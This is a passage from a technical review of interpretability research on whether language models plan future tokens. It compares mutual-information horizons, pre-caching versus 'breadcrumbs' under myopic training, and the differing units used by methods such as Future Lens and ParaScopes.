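The horizon results come from models trained from scratch on synthetic tasks, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 model. In one task, the model continued sequences from an artificial grammar after a prompt of 8 to 24 tokens. The prompt's code shared the most information with the decision state for the first generated token, and about a fifth as much with the state for the eleventh (offset ten, counting from zero). A model with more than 300 million parameters showed the same rapid decline.

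In the other task, path-finding, the prompt listed the links between numbered points in random order, and the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2 through two or four others. Here the shared information stayed high along the route. In the shorter version, the prompt's code shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. Training the model to predict several tokens at once changed the curves only slightly.

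High mutual information doesn't show that the model found the route before it began writing. Every decision state draws on the prompt through attention, and the correct route depends on the links in the prompt. A model that looked up one link at a time would also produce decision states that share information with the prompt.

A second test on the same puzzles is harder to explain this way. Each puzzle had two correct routes and at least one decoy that never reached the goal, and the routes shared no intermediate points. In the shorter version, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route the model did not write as with a decoy. In the longer version, the ratio was 1.45. The prompt contains the links of all the routes, so the model must have at least partly separated the routes that reach the goal from the decoy.

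This matters for transplants, which show one continuation at a time. If a paragraph-break state left two subjects open, the receiving run might write about one and the original run about the other. The comparison would then count as a miss, even though the state carried both options. Mutual information can register both, along with content spread over many positions, which a single-token transplant misses. However, it gives only an average over a dataset and doesn't reveal what the shared information is, whereas a transplant produces text that one can read.

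Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used ordinary web text, but they studied which parts of a prompt share the most information with the next decision and did not measure a horizon. Recent tokens and late layers shared the most. The researchers attribute most of the contribution of the last 16 tokens to the final one, which would support studying a single token's state, but their calculation doesn't establish this. They subtract the information in the first 15 of those tokens from the information in all 16, which gives what the final token adds to the other 15. To support their conclusion, they would need to calculate how much the other 15 add to the final token.

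### Stored for later, or useful by coincidence

Finding information about later text in a hidden state doesn't explain why the model computed that information. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In *pre-caching*, the model computes features at one position because they will be useful later, even if they don't help with the current prediction. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to help later ones.

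The lighthouse example fits the second explanation. To predict "Lighthouses" at the paragraph break, the model has to work out what the next paragraph is about. Every later token can then use that subject without extra computation at the break, and a transplant would carry it over whether or not the model had stored it for those tokens. The rhyme that Gemma 3 27B keeps at a line break is a better candidate for pre-caching, because the first word of the next line seldom depends on the rhyme.

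The difference arises in training. A model uses the same weights at every position, but one can treat the copy used at position $i$ as a separate set, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$, the training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\,\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j>i$ adjust the computation at an earlier position to reduce a later error, which is how a model could learn to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues trained models without these later terms, which they called *myopic training*. A myopic model can still attend to earlier states, but its training does not shape those states for later use. The *myopia gap* is the difference in error between this model and one trained normally.

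They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. The model has to output $x_n$ when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is on. A two-layer model can do this well if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds the stored values later, which is much easier than computing ten sines at once.

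The ordinary models learned to store the sines. When the switch was on 30% of the time, their normalised error was 0.003, against 1.03 for the myopic model. A model that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.26. With the switch on 1% of the time, a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. The ordinary model still learned to compute it, and its error was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model. In a separate test on multiplication, Wu and colleagues found signs that models rely on pre-caching to use filler tokens, which add processing steps but no content.

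The effect was much smaller in natural language. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million text sequences of at most 64 tokens:

| Training | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, with past states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers error by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93, or 94% as much, in the myopic model. At this size, nearly all the benefit of earlier states came without any training signal to make them useful later. The third row is for a model that could use the ordinary model's past states and concentrate on the current token. Its error was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on the current token to help later ones.

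Wu and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The myopia gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. This comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2 because they started from models that had already completed ordinary training. The models may have kept some of their earlier pre-caching, which would make the gap too small. The largest model also received eight times as many training updates as the smallest, because it processed fewer sequences at a time, so some of the growth may reflect longer myopic training.

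Llama 3.2 3B, the model in the main *ParaScopes* experiments, is about as large as the biggest Pythia model, so some of what its paragraph-break states hold could be pre-cached. But the myopia gap doesn't measure what particular tokens carry or how far ahead the model prepares, and sequences of 64 tokens are too short to test preparation for whole paragraphs. Myopic training can show whether a model benefits from learning to prepare for later tokens, which no transplant can, but a transplant can show what one position in a finished model carries without training a second model.

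### Two tokens, a fifth and five revealed tokens

The published numbers differ in where the information comes from, what counts as a match and what the number counts.

| Result | Source of the information | Target | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Lens: up to four tokens | One state, plus the true tokens in between for the learned prompt | GPT-J's most probable token | Positions in the text |
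| Xu and colleagues: above 50% for two of eight tokens | One state | The exact token, with five guesses | Positions in the text |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues: a fifth at offset ten | All the prompt's states | A coarse code for a later state | Information relative to offset zero |
| ParaScopes: about five revealed tokens | Twelve layers at one paragraph break | The meaning of a whole paragraph | Real tokens that give a similar score |
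| Wu and colleagues: a gap of 0.12 | Two separately trained models | The next token | Prediction error, with no distance |

Four and eight tokens are simply the furthest distances that the researchers tested.

An invented example shows how much the units can differ. Suppose a paragraph-break state carries only the fact that the next paragraph is about lighthouses, and that paragraph begins "Lighthouses have guided ships past dangerous coasts for centuries". For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

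A reader like Tele-Lens would probably include "Lighthouses" among its five guesses for the first token and "have" among its five for the second. It would probably miss "guided", because dozens of verbs could come third, so the horizon by this measure would be two tokens. The reader might still get the eighth token, "for", because the word is common enough to be among five guesses even without information about the paragraph.

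For mutual information, suppose the texts in the dataset turn to one of four equally common subjects, so that the subject is worth 2 bits. The decision state for the first word always reveals the subject. Ten tokens later, it reveals the subject in one text out of five, when the model is about to write a word such as "lamp" or "keeper". In the other texts, the model is about to write "the" or "of", and the state has the same code whatever the subject. The shared information is then

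$$0.2 \times 2 = 0.4 \text{ bits}$$

which is a fifth of its initial value. The paragraph-break state still specifies the subject just as fully as before. The measure falls because fewer of the later decisions depend on the subject.

One revealed token of this paragraph is enough to match the state, because the first word identifies the subject. If the paragraph instead began "For centuries, ships have depended on lighthouses", the subject's name would be the eighth token, counting the comma. Matching the same state could then take up to eight revealed tokens, although the state carries no more information.

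This also happens in real data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained networks to predict later tokens from the prompt's states in their larger grammar model, but accuracy was clearly above chance only for the first generated token. Mutual information in that model also fell rapidly, though it followed the trend of the smaller model, which kept about a fifth at an offset of ten. In Qwen3 32B, the answer to a commonsense question was often readable hundreds of tokens before the model wrote it, while predictions of the words in between got worse within a few tokens.

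A conversion between these units would hold only for a particular model and set of texts. One could find it by applying all the methods to the same paragraph breaks and scoring them on the same question, such as whether they identify the next paragraph's subject.
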